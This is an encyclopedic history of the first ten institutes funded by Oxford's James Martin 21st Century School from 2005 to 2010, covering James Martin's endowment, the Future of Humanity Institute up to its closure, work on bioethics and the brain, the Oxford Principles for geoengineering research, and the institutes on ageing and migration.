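# The first institutes of Oxford's James Martin 21st Century School, 2005–2010

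## James Martin's gift and how the School shared it out

The James Martin 21st Century School, renamed the Oxford Martin School in 2010, is a research organisation inside the University of Oxford. Its founder, James Martin, a British-born author and consultant on computing, gave Oxford the money for it in June 2005. The School funds work on problems he expected to shape the century, including climate change, epidemics, ageing populations, inequality and the side effects of new technology. Ten institutes began to receive its funding in 2005, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Ideas into Action* (2015), a report on its first decade. One was the Future of Humanity Institute, which became known for research on threats to human survival. Others studied the brain, the ethics of biology, old age and infectious disease. Seven of the ten were still members at the end of 2010, after a reorganisation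 in which the School took on 19 new projects.

### The donor and his complaint

Martin (1933–2013) studied physics at Keble College, Oxford, in the 1950s and joined IBM in 1959, as Middlebury College noted on his death. He was on sabbatical from IBM in 1977, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013), around the time he published his best-known book, *The Wired Society* (dated 1977 in some accounts and 1978 in others). In it he forecast how computers and telecommunications would change ordinary life, well before most people had seen a computer. He made his fortune from writing, lecturing and consulting. The Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin, 1933* (2013) credits him with 104 books.

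Martin's later book, *The Meaning of the 21st Century*, is closer to what he wanted from Oxford. A visitor from the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, suggested in the institute's *Reinventing the future at Oxford* that the book could be read as a blueprint for the School. Martin thought the present century would make or break humanity, and that many of its problems affected one another.

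He also thought that universities were badly set up to tackle such problems because their researchers had become too specialised. *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) reported this as his main criticism. In *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School*, Garner (2005) reported that Martin drew a contrast with his own student days, when Oxford encouraged undergraduates to sit in on lectures outside their subject. The students he met in 2005 seemed to him to spend all their time on one subject in pursuit of good grades, and he preferred the older way.

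Martin's complaint was about habits of mind, but there was a money problem behind it. Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear home in one discipline, and that his institute began with none of these. A donor who wanted people to work across disciplines therefore had to pay for work that the usual funders would probably turn down.

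The plan for the School came out of a meeting between Martin and John Hood in Bermuda, where Martin had a home. Hood had not yet taken up his post as vice-chancellor, the head of the university. According to Garner, the meeting took place about three years before the gift, and Hood acted on the idea as soon as he reached Oxford. Martin had lived mostly in the United States, but he deliberately chose a British university because he expected an American one to look for technological solutions, and he wanted human ones as well.

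### How much he gave

Newspapers in 2005 reported Martin's gift as £60 million. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* compared it with the £75 million that the Wolfson Foundation had given to various Oxford projects over 40 years. The gift was an endowment, so the university would keep the capital invested and the School would spend the income. This was expected to be about £3 million a year in perpetuity, or 5 per cent of the capital. Some reports loosely called it an "annual endowment" of £3 million.

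Guinnessy also reported the gift in dollars, as $100 million. The James Martin 21st Century School (2009) used the same figure in a newsletter, referring to Martin's "initial gift of $100 million".

The School had £60 million at the start, but many later accounts give a larger sum in pounds. Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter on the Future of Humanity Institute, puts it at more than £70 million. The exchange rate very probably explains the difference. In March 2009 Martin offered to match up to $50 million of new donations, which The Independent converted into £36 million. At that rate, the $100 million of 2005 becomes £72 million. A year later the pound had recovered somewhat, and Philanthropy Impact's *Oxford University matched funding appeal raises $100m in a year* gives the original gift as £66 million. The $150 million in some obituaries, such as Bernews' *Dr. James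 Martin Was An Inspiration To Millions* (2013), equals the 2005 gift plus the 2009 offer.

### Hub and spokes

In 2005 the School's website described its structure as "a hub and changeable spokes", according to Times Higher Education's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* (2005). The hub would consist of a director, a small administrative staff and around ten James Martin Fellows, some from Oxford and some from elsewhere. The spokes were research institutes, each with its own subject. The hub would commission and connect research, and the institutes would do most of it.

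At first the School had no building. Grace Haydon, a press officer at Oxford, told Guinnessy that it was "a virtual school in a way". The institutes were based wherever the university had room for them. The James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization was at the Saïd Business School. The e-Horizons Institute was a joint venture of two existing centres, the Oxford Internet Institute and the Oxford e-Research Centre. The Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with a centre for practical ethics in Littlegate House, on St Ebbe's Street, and the School's own early office was on the same street. The School did not have a permanent home until October 2013, when it moved into the Old Indian Institute in Broad Street.

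This design let the School spend its income on people instead of premises. It also left the institutes partly dependent on the departments whose narrowness Martin disliked. Sandberg recalls that, when choosing some of its early researchers, the Future of Humanity Institute had to consider whether the outside faculty members on its appointment panels could follow the candidates' work.

In June 2005 the university expected to announce a director later that summer, but Ian Goldin, a development economist and former vice-president of the World Bank, took up the post only in September 2006, fifteen months after the gift. The School counts him as its founding director, and his retrospective, *A new chapter for the Oxford Martin School* (Goldin, 2016), mentions no acting head before him. He remembers a start-up with "no real infrastructure", where one of the first tasks was to find a temporary office.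 The School began funding the ten institutes in 2005, so the first choices about who should get Martin's money came before Goldin arrived.

### Three years of money, with one exception

The School funded an institute for three years, on the basis of a project outline with clearly defined objectives. This made the spokes "changeable", because the School could stop funding an institute when its term ended and use the income for another. Sandberg confirms the rule for the Future of Humanity Institute, which began with a three-year term. The School's list of funding dates also fits the rule, since two of the ten institutes were funded only from 2005 to 2008.

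The one exception to the three-year limit was the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization, which Martin had paid for before he founded the School. Its task was to bring together the work of the other institutes. Exempting it made some sense, because an institute that connects the others is hard to judge against the objectives of a single project, and it would be of little use if it closed just as the others were producing results.

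It is less clear that one institute could do this job, or that it was the only part of the School doing it. In Times Higher Education's *The developing world must have a central say on climate change* (2006), Goldin described building bridges between the institutes as his own task. Sandberg writes that the Future of Humanity Institute's role in the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the others dealt with more specific topics. So by late 2006 at least three parts of a small organisation could claim some responsibility for the broad view.

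### What £3 million a year could buy

These figures are hypothetical calculations, not recorded grants. If the hub had cost nothing, £3 million a year split equally among ten institutes would have given each £300,000. If the hub had taken a share equal to each institute's, each would have received about £273,000. But a hub with a director, staff and ten fellows probably cost more than that. If it took a third of the income, each institute would have had £200,000 a year, or £600,000 over a three-year term.

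The shares were surely unequal, since a laboratory costs more to run than a group of philosophers. Still, the order of magnitude looks right for the one institute whose early size is on record. Ough describes the Future of Humanity Institute's seed grant as enough for a few people for three years, and Sandberg counts only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period. The School's later average is also in this range. Between 2005 and 2015 it raised and invested £50 million in 45 research teams, an average of £1.1 million each, often over five years or more.

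Sums like these could start an institute but not sustain a large one, so outside grants mattered from the beginning. Garner reported in the week of the launch that the School already had a £7.2 million government contract for work on climate change, more than two years of income from Martin's endowment. The money presumably belonged to research already under way at Oxford, since a school only days old could hardly have won such a contract by itself.

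Ough describes how one institute got its share. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher with a research post at Oxford, heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, a fellow philosopher. Both were interested in human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities or lifespan beyond treating illness. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors. According to institute legend, he won Martin over at a dinner by talking about human extinction. Bostrom no longer remembers when each dinner took place and says there was no single turning point.

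Savulescu also came to direct one of the ten institutes. The story suggests that access to the donor helped, though two friends with related interests do not prove that the School chose its institutes through personal contacts. In 2015, by contrast, the School introduced research competitions on set themes.

### The ten founding institutes

The table shows the ten institutes that the School lists as funded from 2005. Bostrom, Susan Greenfield, Steve Rayner, Sarah Harper and Diana Liverman led their institutes at or near the start. The names marked "latest" come from the School's 2015 list of current or most recent directors, so someone else may have held those posts first.

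| Institute | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom | Big-picture questions about humanity's long-term future |
| Institute for the Future of the Mind | Susan Greenfield | The brain and the mind |
| Programme on the Ethics of the New Biosciences | Julian Savulescu (latest) | Moral questions raised by advances in biology |
| Institute for Science, Innovation and Society (at first the James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization) | Steve Rayner | How science and technology affect society |
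| Oxford Institute of Ageing | Sarah Harper | Ageing populations |
| International Migration Institute | Hein de Haas and Oliver Bakewell (latest) | Migration between countries |
| Institute for Emerging Infections | Rodney Phillips and Angela McLean (latest) | New and changing infectious diseases |
| e-Horizons Institute | William Dutton and Paul Jeffreys (latest) | Wider social and economic effects of advances in computing for research |
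| Climate Policy Group, Environmental Change Institute | Diana Liverman | Climate policy |
| World Education Institute | Tom Benson and Angus Hawkins (latest) | Education around the world |

School funding began in 2005, but not every institute opened that year. The Future of Humanity Institute and e-Horizons did. The visitor from the Institute for the Future dated the James Martin Institute to 2004 and called it the first of the ten. The Breakthrough Institute's *Steve Rayner* names Rayner as the James Martin Institute's founding director. He had been in Oxford since 2002. The Oxford Institute of Ageing and the Environmental Change Institute were also older than the gift, and School funding went to only one group within the Environmental Change Institute.

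It is slightly unclear when the new research began. The Independent reported in June 2005 that research programmes would begin in October 2006, but the Future of Humanity Institute moved sooner. It interviewed Sandberg in July 2005 and counted its publications from that November. It had the most reason to start early because Martin's money was its initial funding, whereas the older institutes could add their share to work they were already doing.

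## The institutes on humanity's future, bioethics and the brain

### The Future of Humanity Institute up to 2010

On its website, the Future of Humanity Institute described itself as part of both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy, which handled its administration. Sandberg puts the School's original grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. In October 2005 the institute's stated aim was to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". Three years later it promised only excellent scholarship on big-picture questions.

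The James Martin 21st Century School's *Summer Newsletter 2010* listed three lines of work: global catastrophic risks that might end in human extinction, enhancement technologies that might change human nature, and the methodological problems of studying them.

The institute's early work was mainly on human enhancement. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was its part of ENHANCE, a European Union project on the ethics and social effects of enhancement. The institute studied ways of improving mental abilities with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, its neighbour in Littlegate House.

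In 2006 Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord, later a senior researcher at the institute, published the "reversal test", a check for bias in favour of the status quo. If someone objects to a drug that would make people more intelligent, and also to one that would make people less intelligent, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. The test does not prove that enhancement is good, and an opponent can pass it by giving a reason, for instance that any large change in either direction would be disruptive.

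The work on method dealt with a difficulty common to most catastrophes: nobody can estimate their probability by counting past cases. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg examined one version of it in 2010. When scientists calculate that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that they have made a mistake somewhere may be much larger than the probability they arrive at. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

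P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety study puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the study is wrong, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the study's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Ord and his colleagues applied this reasoning to the fear that particle accelerators might create something that destroys the planet. According to Sandberg, they showed that earlier risk analyses were somewhat flawed. The possibility of error limits how reassuring a very low risk estimate can be, though it does not mean that accelerators are dangerous.

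Also in 2010, Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom described a bias they called "anthropic shadow". A disaster large enough to have prevented human evolution cannot appear in our past, however often such disasters strike planets like ours, because we would not be here to look back on it. The record may therefore make the worst kinds of catastrophe look rarer than they are.

The institute's work on catastrophic risk did the most to build a new field. Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 576-page collection of essays published in July 2008. Its subjects include asteroid impacts, nuclear war and advanced nanotechnology, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Two weeks after the book came out, the institute held a four-day conference on the same theme at the Saïd Business School, which James Martin attended. The day after the conference ended,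 researchers and policy specialists met at the School to draw up recommendations to government, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the Future of Humanity Institute's website for the book and the conference.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at the conference to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median guess was 19 per cent for human extinction from any cause and 5 per cent for extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The survey was informal, and the respondents had chosen to spend several days discussing catastrophe, so the numbers are better evidence of the group's beliefs than of the actual danger. The AI figure is still interesting because most attendees worked on other risks.

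Sandberg and Bostrom also published *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* in 2008, following a workshop the year before. Whole brain emulation would mean copying the working structure of a brain into software that would behave as the brain does. The 130-page report divided the task into scanning the tissue, turning the scans into a model of the neurons and their connections, and running the model on a computer. It turned an idea from science fiction into a list of technical problems, such as how fine a scan would have to be. The field has stayed small, but Sandberg judges that many of the hopes of 2007 had become practical by a follow-up workshop in 2023.

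The institute also reached people outside academia through Overcoming Bias, a group blog on rationality and the future that began in November 2006. The School's *Spring Newsletter* (2009) announced a sister blog, Less Wrong, for people who wanted to practise "the art of human rationality". Overcoming Bias later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and research associate of the institute, while Less Wrong grew into a forum. Ough traces the rationalist community, whose members try to correct biases in their own thinking, to the two blogs.

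Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, a large output for such a small group. Sandberg recalls that the staff sometimes had to research less relevant topics to pay the bills, and that this caused some worry about a lack of focus.

### The turn to artificial intelligence

The School did not mention AI in its 2010 summary of the institute, although Bostrom had written about the danger for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer best known for his warnings about AI, had also spoken at the 2008 conference. According to Sandberg, AI was one of the risks that most concerned the staff but was not yet a core part of their academic research.

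This changed because of a book Bostrom began writing in 2009 about existential risk, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where participants received an early manuscript. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on technical AI safety. Bostrom published the book as *Superintelligence* in 2014. He argued that a machine far more capable than people might be impossible to stop if its makers had given it the wrong goal.

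Enhancement became a less prominent topic in the same years. Sandberg writes that the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and that the likely effects of enhancement looked minor compared with those of AI and global catastrophes.

By 2015 the Oxford Martin School listed AI first, ahead of biotechnology, among the technologies that could transform human life or endanger civilisation. It also credited the institute's research with prompting a $10 million programme on reducing risk, funded by Elon Musk, from which the institute received £1 million. The omission of AI from the School's earlier summary probably reflects timing more than a lack of interest, since the School wrote it only about six months before the first AI conference.

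### Growth and closure

After *Superintelligence* the institute raised money much more easily. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about ten times the School's original support. Shortly before the pandemic the institute had around 40 staff. Its largest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Ord wrote about existential risk for general readers in *The Precipice* (2020).

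By then relations with the Faculty of Philosophy were poor. The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and much of the 2018 grant remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had invented a joke unit, the Oxford, equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant paid into the institute's account. In a comment reported by the Oxford Times, Bostrom complained of a pressure to conform. He also pointed out that most of his researchers were not philosophers.

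The university gave a much less specific account. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The university said it recognised the institute's contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It told Cherwell, a student newspaper, that the closure was a "difficult decision". Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

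The institute appears to have contributed to its own troubles. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who once worked there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough describes were small, such as travelling without risk assessments and failing to cancel a guest's SIM card, which the faculty ended up paying for. In his 2021 resignation letter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the institute's training programme for young researchers, criticised Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that the institute put too little effort into those relations. The Global Priorities Institute, another young group with big-picture interests, was still operating in the same faculty when Bostrom's institute closed, so bureaucracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

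A scandal added to the strain in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the closure. The conflict predated the email's publication, as the hiring freeze had begun more than two years earlier.

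### The ethics of new biology and the war on ageing

Savulescu's Programme on the Ethics of the New Biosciences worked closer to existing medicine, asking what limits society should place on the research, development and use of techniques such as stem cell science, cloning, artificial reproduction and genetic engineering. According to the James Martin 21st Century School, the programme's team of ethicists, doctors, scientists and experts in law and policy aimed to help policy makers reach rational decisions. The programme's events in spring 2009 included a workshop on genetic tests sold directly to the public and a lecture on whether psychopaths are responsible for their actions.

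Savulescu took a position on where the limits should lie. In 2009 the programme issued a policy briefing, "Why we need a war on ageing", based on his talk at that year's World Economic Forum. The School printed part of it in its newsletter.

Savulescu begins the briefing by denying that humans have a normal lifespan. Life expectancy was about 23 years in ancient Rome and about 64 worldwide in 2009. In the countries where it was highest, it had risen by three months a year for 150 years. He then rejects the distinction between ageing and disease because he finds no meaningful genetic or biochemical difference between them.

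Savulescu also does not think that ageing serves a purpose. Few people in the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, lived long enough to grow old, so natural selection did little to strengthen their defences against ageing. Tortoises had shells to protect them from accidents, so more of them survived to benefit from such defences, and they can live for 150 years or more. Age-related causes kill 100,000 of the 150,000 people who die each day. Savulescu concludes that scientists should learn why some animals age so slowly and use that knowledge to delay ageing in humans.

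Savulescu's argument is weakest in its use of averages. Roman life expectancy was as low as 23 largely because so many people died in childhood, and those who survived it could live for decades more. Much of the later rise also came from saving the young from infections. Medicine has allowed more people to reach old age, but this does not show that it can slow ageing itself. Someone could accept all of Savulescu's figures and still believe in a natural span of eighty or ninety years. The objection does not affect his biochemical argument, which gives a reason to study ageing as one would study a disease, but little reason to expect quick success.

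Savulescu and Bostrom edited *Human Enhancement* (2009), a collection of essays by leading ethicists on how far people should use technology to make better human beings. Its topics include changes to human nature and drugs in sport. In their chapter, Bostrom and Sandberg turn the common suspicion that nature knows best into a question: if a change would be so good for us, why has it not already evolved?

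They accept several kinds of answer. Circumstances may have changed, so that a trait that once wasted scarce food is no longer a disadvantage. Evolution may have favoured reproduction at the expense of something people value more, such as happiness. Or evolution may have had no way of producing the improvement. If none of these answers works for an enhancement, it is more likely to have hidden drawbacks. Savulescu's argument about the tortoise has the same form, since it explains why evolution would have done little to improve old age even if longer lives are good for us.

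By the end of 2010 the programme had become the Institute for Science and Ethics. The Oxford Martin School's *Newsletter* (2010) reported that one of the institute's members, Russell Powell, had testified to the US Presidential Commission on Bioethics about synthetic biology, and that another, Bennett Foddy, had won a fellowship to study the ethical use of life-extending technology. School funding for the institute ended in 2012, but Savulescu remained involved with the School and in 2015 became one of three directors of its new programme on collective responsibility for infectious disease.

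### The Institute for the Future of the Mind

Susan Greenfield, a pharmacologist and member of the House of Lords, led an institute whose subject changed even more than that of Bostrom's. It first focused on how technology affects minds and learning. By the summer of 2010, the James Martin 21st Century School described the institute as searching for the cause of Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and similar diseases, with the ultimate aim of treating them.

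On 12 February 2009, in a House of Lords debate on social networking sites, Greenfield said that new ways of interacting might "infantilise" the minds of a generation. She feared short attention spans, less empathy and a weaker sense of identity. She reasoned that because the brain adapts to its surroundings, children who spend hours in front of a screen would develop brains suited to quick rewards and to company without body language. Newspapers around the world reported the speech.

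Other scientists objected that she had no evidence for her conjecture. In *The debate over digital technology and young people*, a 2015 editorial in the medical journal BMJ, Vaughan Bell, Dorothy Bishop and Andrew Przybylski complained that Greenfield had ignored repeated calls to publish her claims in the scientific literature, where specialists could check them, and that she confused correlation with causation.

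Greenfield had already answered this kind of criticism in a 2011 interview with New Scientist, saying there was plenty of evidence. She cited a brain-imaging study that had found differences between adolescents with "internet addiction" and others. But the study had only 18 people in each group and looked at heavy users with a diagnosed problem, not ordinary users of social networks. It also could not show whether the internet had changed their brains or whether existing differences had made them more prone to overuse. Her critics had the stronger argument, because all learning changes the brain, and a change alone does not show whether a particular activity is harmful.

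Her theory of neurodegeneration is easier to test. It starts with natural molecules that help neurons grow in the developing brain. A mature brain no longer needs this growth signal, but an injury or other trigger may switch it back on. The signal works partly by letting calcium into the cell, and an amount of calcium that helps a young neuron grow can kill an older one. The damage then prompts more of the signal, and the disease spreads. If this is right, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's may share a mechanism despite their different symptoms.

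The School's funding for the institute ended in 2011, and Greenfield pursued the theory through Neuro-Bio, a company she founded. The theory's main suspected cause is T14, a 14-amino-acid fragment of an enzyme found in the brain. In *A novel process driving Alzheimer's disease validated in a mouse model* (2022), Sara Garcia-Ratés, Greenfield and colleagues reported that T14 increased in human brains as Alzheimer's progressed.

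They also treated mice that carried human mutations linked to inherited Alzheimer's. For 14 weeks the mice received nasal doses of a ring-shaped version of T14 that blocks the original from acting on neurons. Afterwards the mice had less amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's, and were as good as healthy mice at telling a new object from a familiar one. This is encouraging for the theory, but the evidence comes from a company with a treatment to develop, and other drugs that reduced amyloid in mice later failed in patients.

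## The institutes on science and society, ageing, migration and infection

### The Institute for Science, Innovation and Society

Steve Rayner's James Martin Institute for Science and Civilization opened in 2004, a year before the School. It was the only institute exempt from the three-year limit on funding, and its task was to connect the work of the others.

The Institute for the Future (IFTF) had high hopes for the James Martin Institute. In IFTF's *Visit to the James Martin Institute*, a visitor saw its location in a business school as a sign of "a real desire to do stuff" and to bring academics together with people from business and government. IFTF also suggested that the institute could transform the study of the future, a field with few core texts, no clear career path and little agreement on what makes a forecast good.

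There is little sign that the institute did much coordinating. In March 2009, on its fifth anniversary, it became the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society. The James Martin 21st Century School said the new name reflected a sharper focus in its research, which now had four areas: science and technology studies (how scientists work and how society shapes what they produce), futures research, complex systems, and "governance, accountability and innovation". None of the four involved linking the School's other institutes. By then the School was running its own seminar series and presenting several institutes together at the World Economic Forum, so coordination had probably passed to the hub.

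At the institute, Felix Reed-Tsochas studied how applications spread among 50 million Facebook users. According to the Oxford Martin School, he found a tipping point: an application either spread to many of its users' friends or had no influence at all. Peter Healey and Rayner edited *Unnatural Selection* (2009), a book on the challenges of "engineering tomorrow's people", a subject close to the work on human enhancement under Bostrom and Savulescu.

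### Rules for engineering the climate

Rayner also helped write an early and influential set of rules for geoengineering, meaning deliberate, large-scale intervention in the Earth's climate to counteract global warming. Some techniques would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and others would reflect a little sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying particles into the stratosphere. Spraying might be cheap enough for one country to try alone, and temperatures could rise quickly if that country suddenly stopped.

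In September 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, called for rules to cover research on geoengineering as well as its use. Rayner and Catherine Redgwell, an international lawyer at University College London, had served on the society's working group. When a House of Commons committee opened an inquiry, they sent it a five-page proposal with Savulescu, the Cardiff psychologist Nick Pidgeon and Tim Kruger, who was working on a way to make the ocean absorb more carbon. *Memorandum on draft principles for the conduct of geoengineering research* (Rayner, Redgwell and colleagues, 2009) set out what became known as the Oxford Principles.

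They assumed that at least some research should go ahead. If the world failed to cut its emissions, they argued, governments might turn to geoengineering even without research, and would then choose a technique without knowing which carried the least risk. This is a good argument for research. They also noted that no empirical evidence suggested that research would undermine efforts to cut emissions. This argument is weaker, because so little research had taken place by 2009 that there could hardly have been much evidence either way.

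The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee endorsed all five principles in *The Regulation of Geoengineering*, published in March 2010, but asked for more detail on three of them.

The first principle was "Geoengineering to be regulated as a public good". Companies could take part, but public bodies would regulate them in the public interest, since nobody can opt out of a changed climate. John Virgoe, a witness at the inquiry, asked which public this meant. Some populations might gain from a warmer world and object to anyone cooling it again. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the government, feared that companies would not invest without patents.

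Rayner, Heyward and colleagues (2013), in *The Oxford Principles*, answered King by allowing patents but opposing exclusive private control of the technology. They left Virgoe's question open, listing several standards for judging whether a scheme benefits everyone, so the same principle could permit or forbid a scheme depending on the standard used. For example, a scheme might save two countries from severe heat but cause a drought in a third. Under one standard, it could go ahead only if the third country ended up no worse off. Under a weaker one, it could go ahead if the two winners gained enough to compensate the loser, even if they never did.

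The second principle, public participation, would require researchers to notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, to obtain their consent in advance. National or local agreement would probably be enough for a project that captured carbon and buried it within one country, but spraying particles into the stratosphere would probably need global agreement. Virgoe doubted that anyone knew how to consult a global public without giving some countries more of a say than others. The committee wanted to know whether those affected could veto a test.

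Rayner and colleagues declined to settle this in advance because, they argued, political cultures differ. They suggested that in some places people might count as consenting to whatever a legitimate authority decided, even if they disliked it. That is a large concession, because a government could then claim to have met the principle without asking anyone.

The third principle called for researchers to disclose their plans and publish all their results, including negative ones. The committee agreed, wanted no exceptions, and proposed an international database of research. Jason Blackstock, another witness, warned that secret work on reflecting sunlight would make countries suspect one another of seeking control of the climate, and might lead them to start their own secret programmes.

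In the Department of Energy and Climate Change's *Government Response to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010), ministers agreed with openness in general but kept exceptions for commercial rights, security and personal confidentiality. Rayner and colleagues rejected any exception for national security. They admitted that published research might help someone with bad intentions, and compared the problem to a dispute over two papers on a mutated bird flu virus. An American advisory board first wanted key details removed from the papers, then decided that publishing them in full would serve the public better. This case shows that secrecy is not always the safer choice, but it may still be safer in other cases.

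Under the fourth principle, a body independent of the researchers would assess the environmental, social and economic impacts of their work. It would also look out for lock-in, where a technology becomes hard to abandon because people have invested so much in it. The committee asked what counted as an impact and who would compensate the victims of a project that went wrong. Compensation is especially difficult because bad weather happens anyway, so it might be impossible to tell whether an experiment had caused a flood. Maarten van Aalst, also a witness, added that purely economic assessments tend to give little weight to the most vulnerable people.

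Under the fifth principle, "Governance before deployment", nobody should decide to use geoengineering until strong institutions exist to control it. This principle met the least opposition, but its drafters acknowledged that finding out whether some techniques work might require a test so large and so long that it would amount to using them. The rule could therefore take effect too late, which makes the controls on research in the other four principles important.

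The committee considered adding the precautionary principle, which in its strictest form would block an activity until it was clearly safe. It decided against this because a strict version might stop careful researchers while others carried on in secret.

Critics also complained that the principles were too vague. A 2012 editorial in Nature noted that they did not tell anyone what to do. Rayner and colleagues replied that one detailed set of rules could not cover techniques as different as burying carbon and reflecting sunlight. They pointed to medicine, where a rule against negligence is useful even though nobody can list every negligent act in advance.

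They also proposed that before each stage of a project, from computer simulation to laboratory work to field trials, researchers write down how they intended to follow all five principles. An outside reviewer could refuse to let them proceed. A university ethics committee might be enough for a simulation, but a test with effects across borders would need reviewers from every country it might affect.

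A British project called SPICE had already used staged reviews of this kind. It planned a field trial of equipment for delivering particles to the stratosphere, but the trial was put on hold for more consultation. The project later cancelled the trial for other reasons, amid a dispute over patents. Rayner and his colleagues judged that the review had worked well. The case showed that a review could delay a trial, which the principles could not do by themselves.

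Another criticism is that the principles deal mainly with procedure, so a project could follow every step and still be unjust to the people it harmed. In 2018 the philosophers Stephen Gardiner and Augustin Fragnière proposed the Tollgate Principles, which put more weight on values such as justice and respect. Gardiner and Obst (2026), in *Beware the Toll dodgers*, defended them as requirements that anyone serious about the ethics of solar geoengineering has to meet.

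The Oxford Principles spread quickly. According to the Oxford Martin School, an international meeting of experts at Asilomar in California generally endorsed them in 2010. Rayner and his colleagues later wrote that the British government had also endorsed them, but this overstated its response. The Department of Energy and Climate Change welcomed the outline but said that the details needed "more in-depth discussion".

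SRM360's *Can Formal SRM Governance Be Built From Informal Principles?* (2025) compared ten sets of proposals for governing research on reflecting sunlight. The Oxford Principles were the earliest, and eight of the nine later sets referred to them or at least partly endorsed them. All ten were voluntary and lacked the oversight needed to enforce them, and most of their authors worked in rich countries. *Who decides?*, published in November 2026 by ARIA, a British research agency with a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate, reported that there was still no agreement on who would decide whether to use such techniques. The Oxford Principles have been a successful starting point for other academics, but they have not produced the institutions that the fifth principle requires.

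Rayner died in 2020. His institute, InSIS, has moved from the business school to Oxford's School of Anthropology and Museum Ethnography. According to its *About Us* page, it remains a member of the Oxford Martin School and still receives money from it. *The Institute for Science, Innovation and Society*, published by the Oxford Martin School, lists cities, food and the ownership of biological discoveries among the institute's research topics.

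### The Oxford Institute of Ageing

Savulescu wanted scientists to slow ageing, while Sarah Harper's institute studied how societies would cope with the population ageing already under way. The James Martin 21st Century School's *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* gave the projections behind the institute's work. By 2030, half the population of western Europe would be over 50. By 2050, the world would have 2 billion older people, 500 million of them over 80.

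Such figures are more reliable than most forecasts about 2050 because the people they count had already been born. Anyone over 80 in 2050 was at least 40 in 2010, so the number depends mainly on how long they live. The European figure is a little less certain because it is a share of the population. A rise in births or the arrival of many young migrants would lower it without changing the number of older people.

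The totals also give little indication of what life will be like in an older society. Many people may go on working and helping their families if they stay healthy into their seventies, but the same number of older people would need far more care if they spent their extra years in poor health. Harper's institute therefore studied families, politics and consumer behaviour as well as medical and social services, and made recommendations to governments and businesses.

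Harper and Robin Mann of Bangor University won a grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, to study grandparents in bilingual Welsh families. In October 2010 the institute organised a three-day conference on ageing at the University of Mexico, which the Oxford Martin School described as "a first for Latin America". Participants discussed health care, pensions and how an older population affects cities.

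The institute on ageing was older than the School, and membership brought it extra money and some unusual partners. George Leeson, a colleague of Harper's, worked with Bostrom on teaching materials for Cushing Academy, a secondary school in Massachusetts, about the trends shaping the century. The institute and the School also planned a series of seminars for early 2011 on what people owe to the next generation. The question bears on ageing research because pensions and care for the old usually depend on taxes paid by the young.

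By 2015 it had become the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing, with Harper and Leeson as directors. The new name makes clear that it studies the changing make-up of populations rather than the biology of growing old. The Oxford Martin School was still funding it then, ten years after the first grant.

### The International Migration Institute

School funding helped to set up the International Migration Institute in Oxford's Department of International Development in 2005. By 2010 its director was Robin Cohen, a professor of development studies. Its researchers studied who migrates, where they go and why, and how migration affects the countries that receive them and the places they leave.

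The Oxford Martin School contrasted this approach with the usual "receiving country" bias. A government worried about arrivals tends to study migrants only once they reach its border, so it learns little about why they left, why their neighbours stayed, or how many others moved somewhere closer to home.

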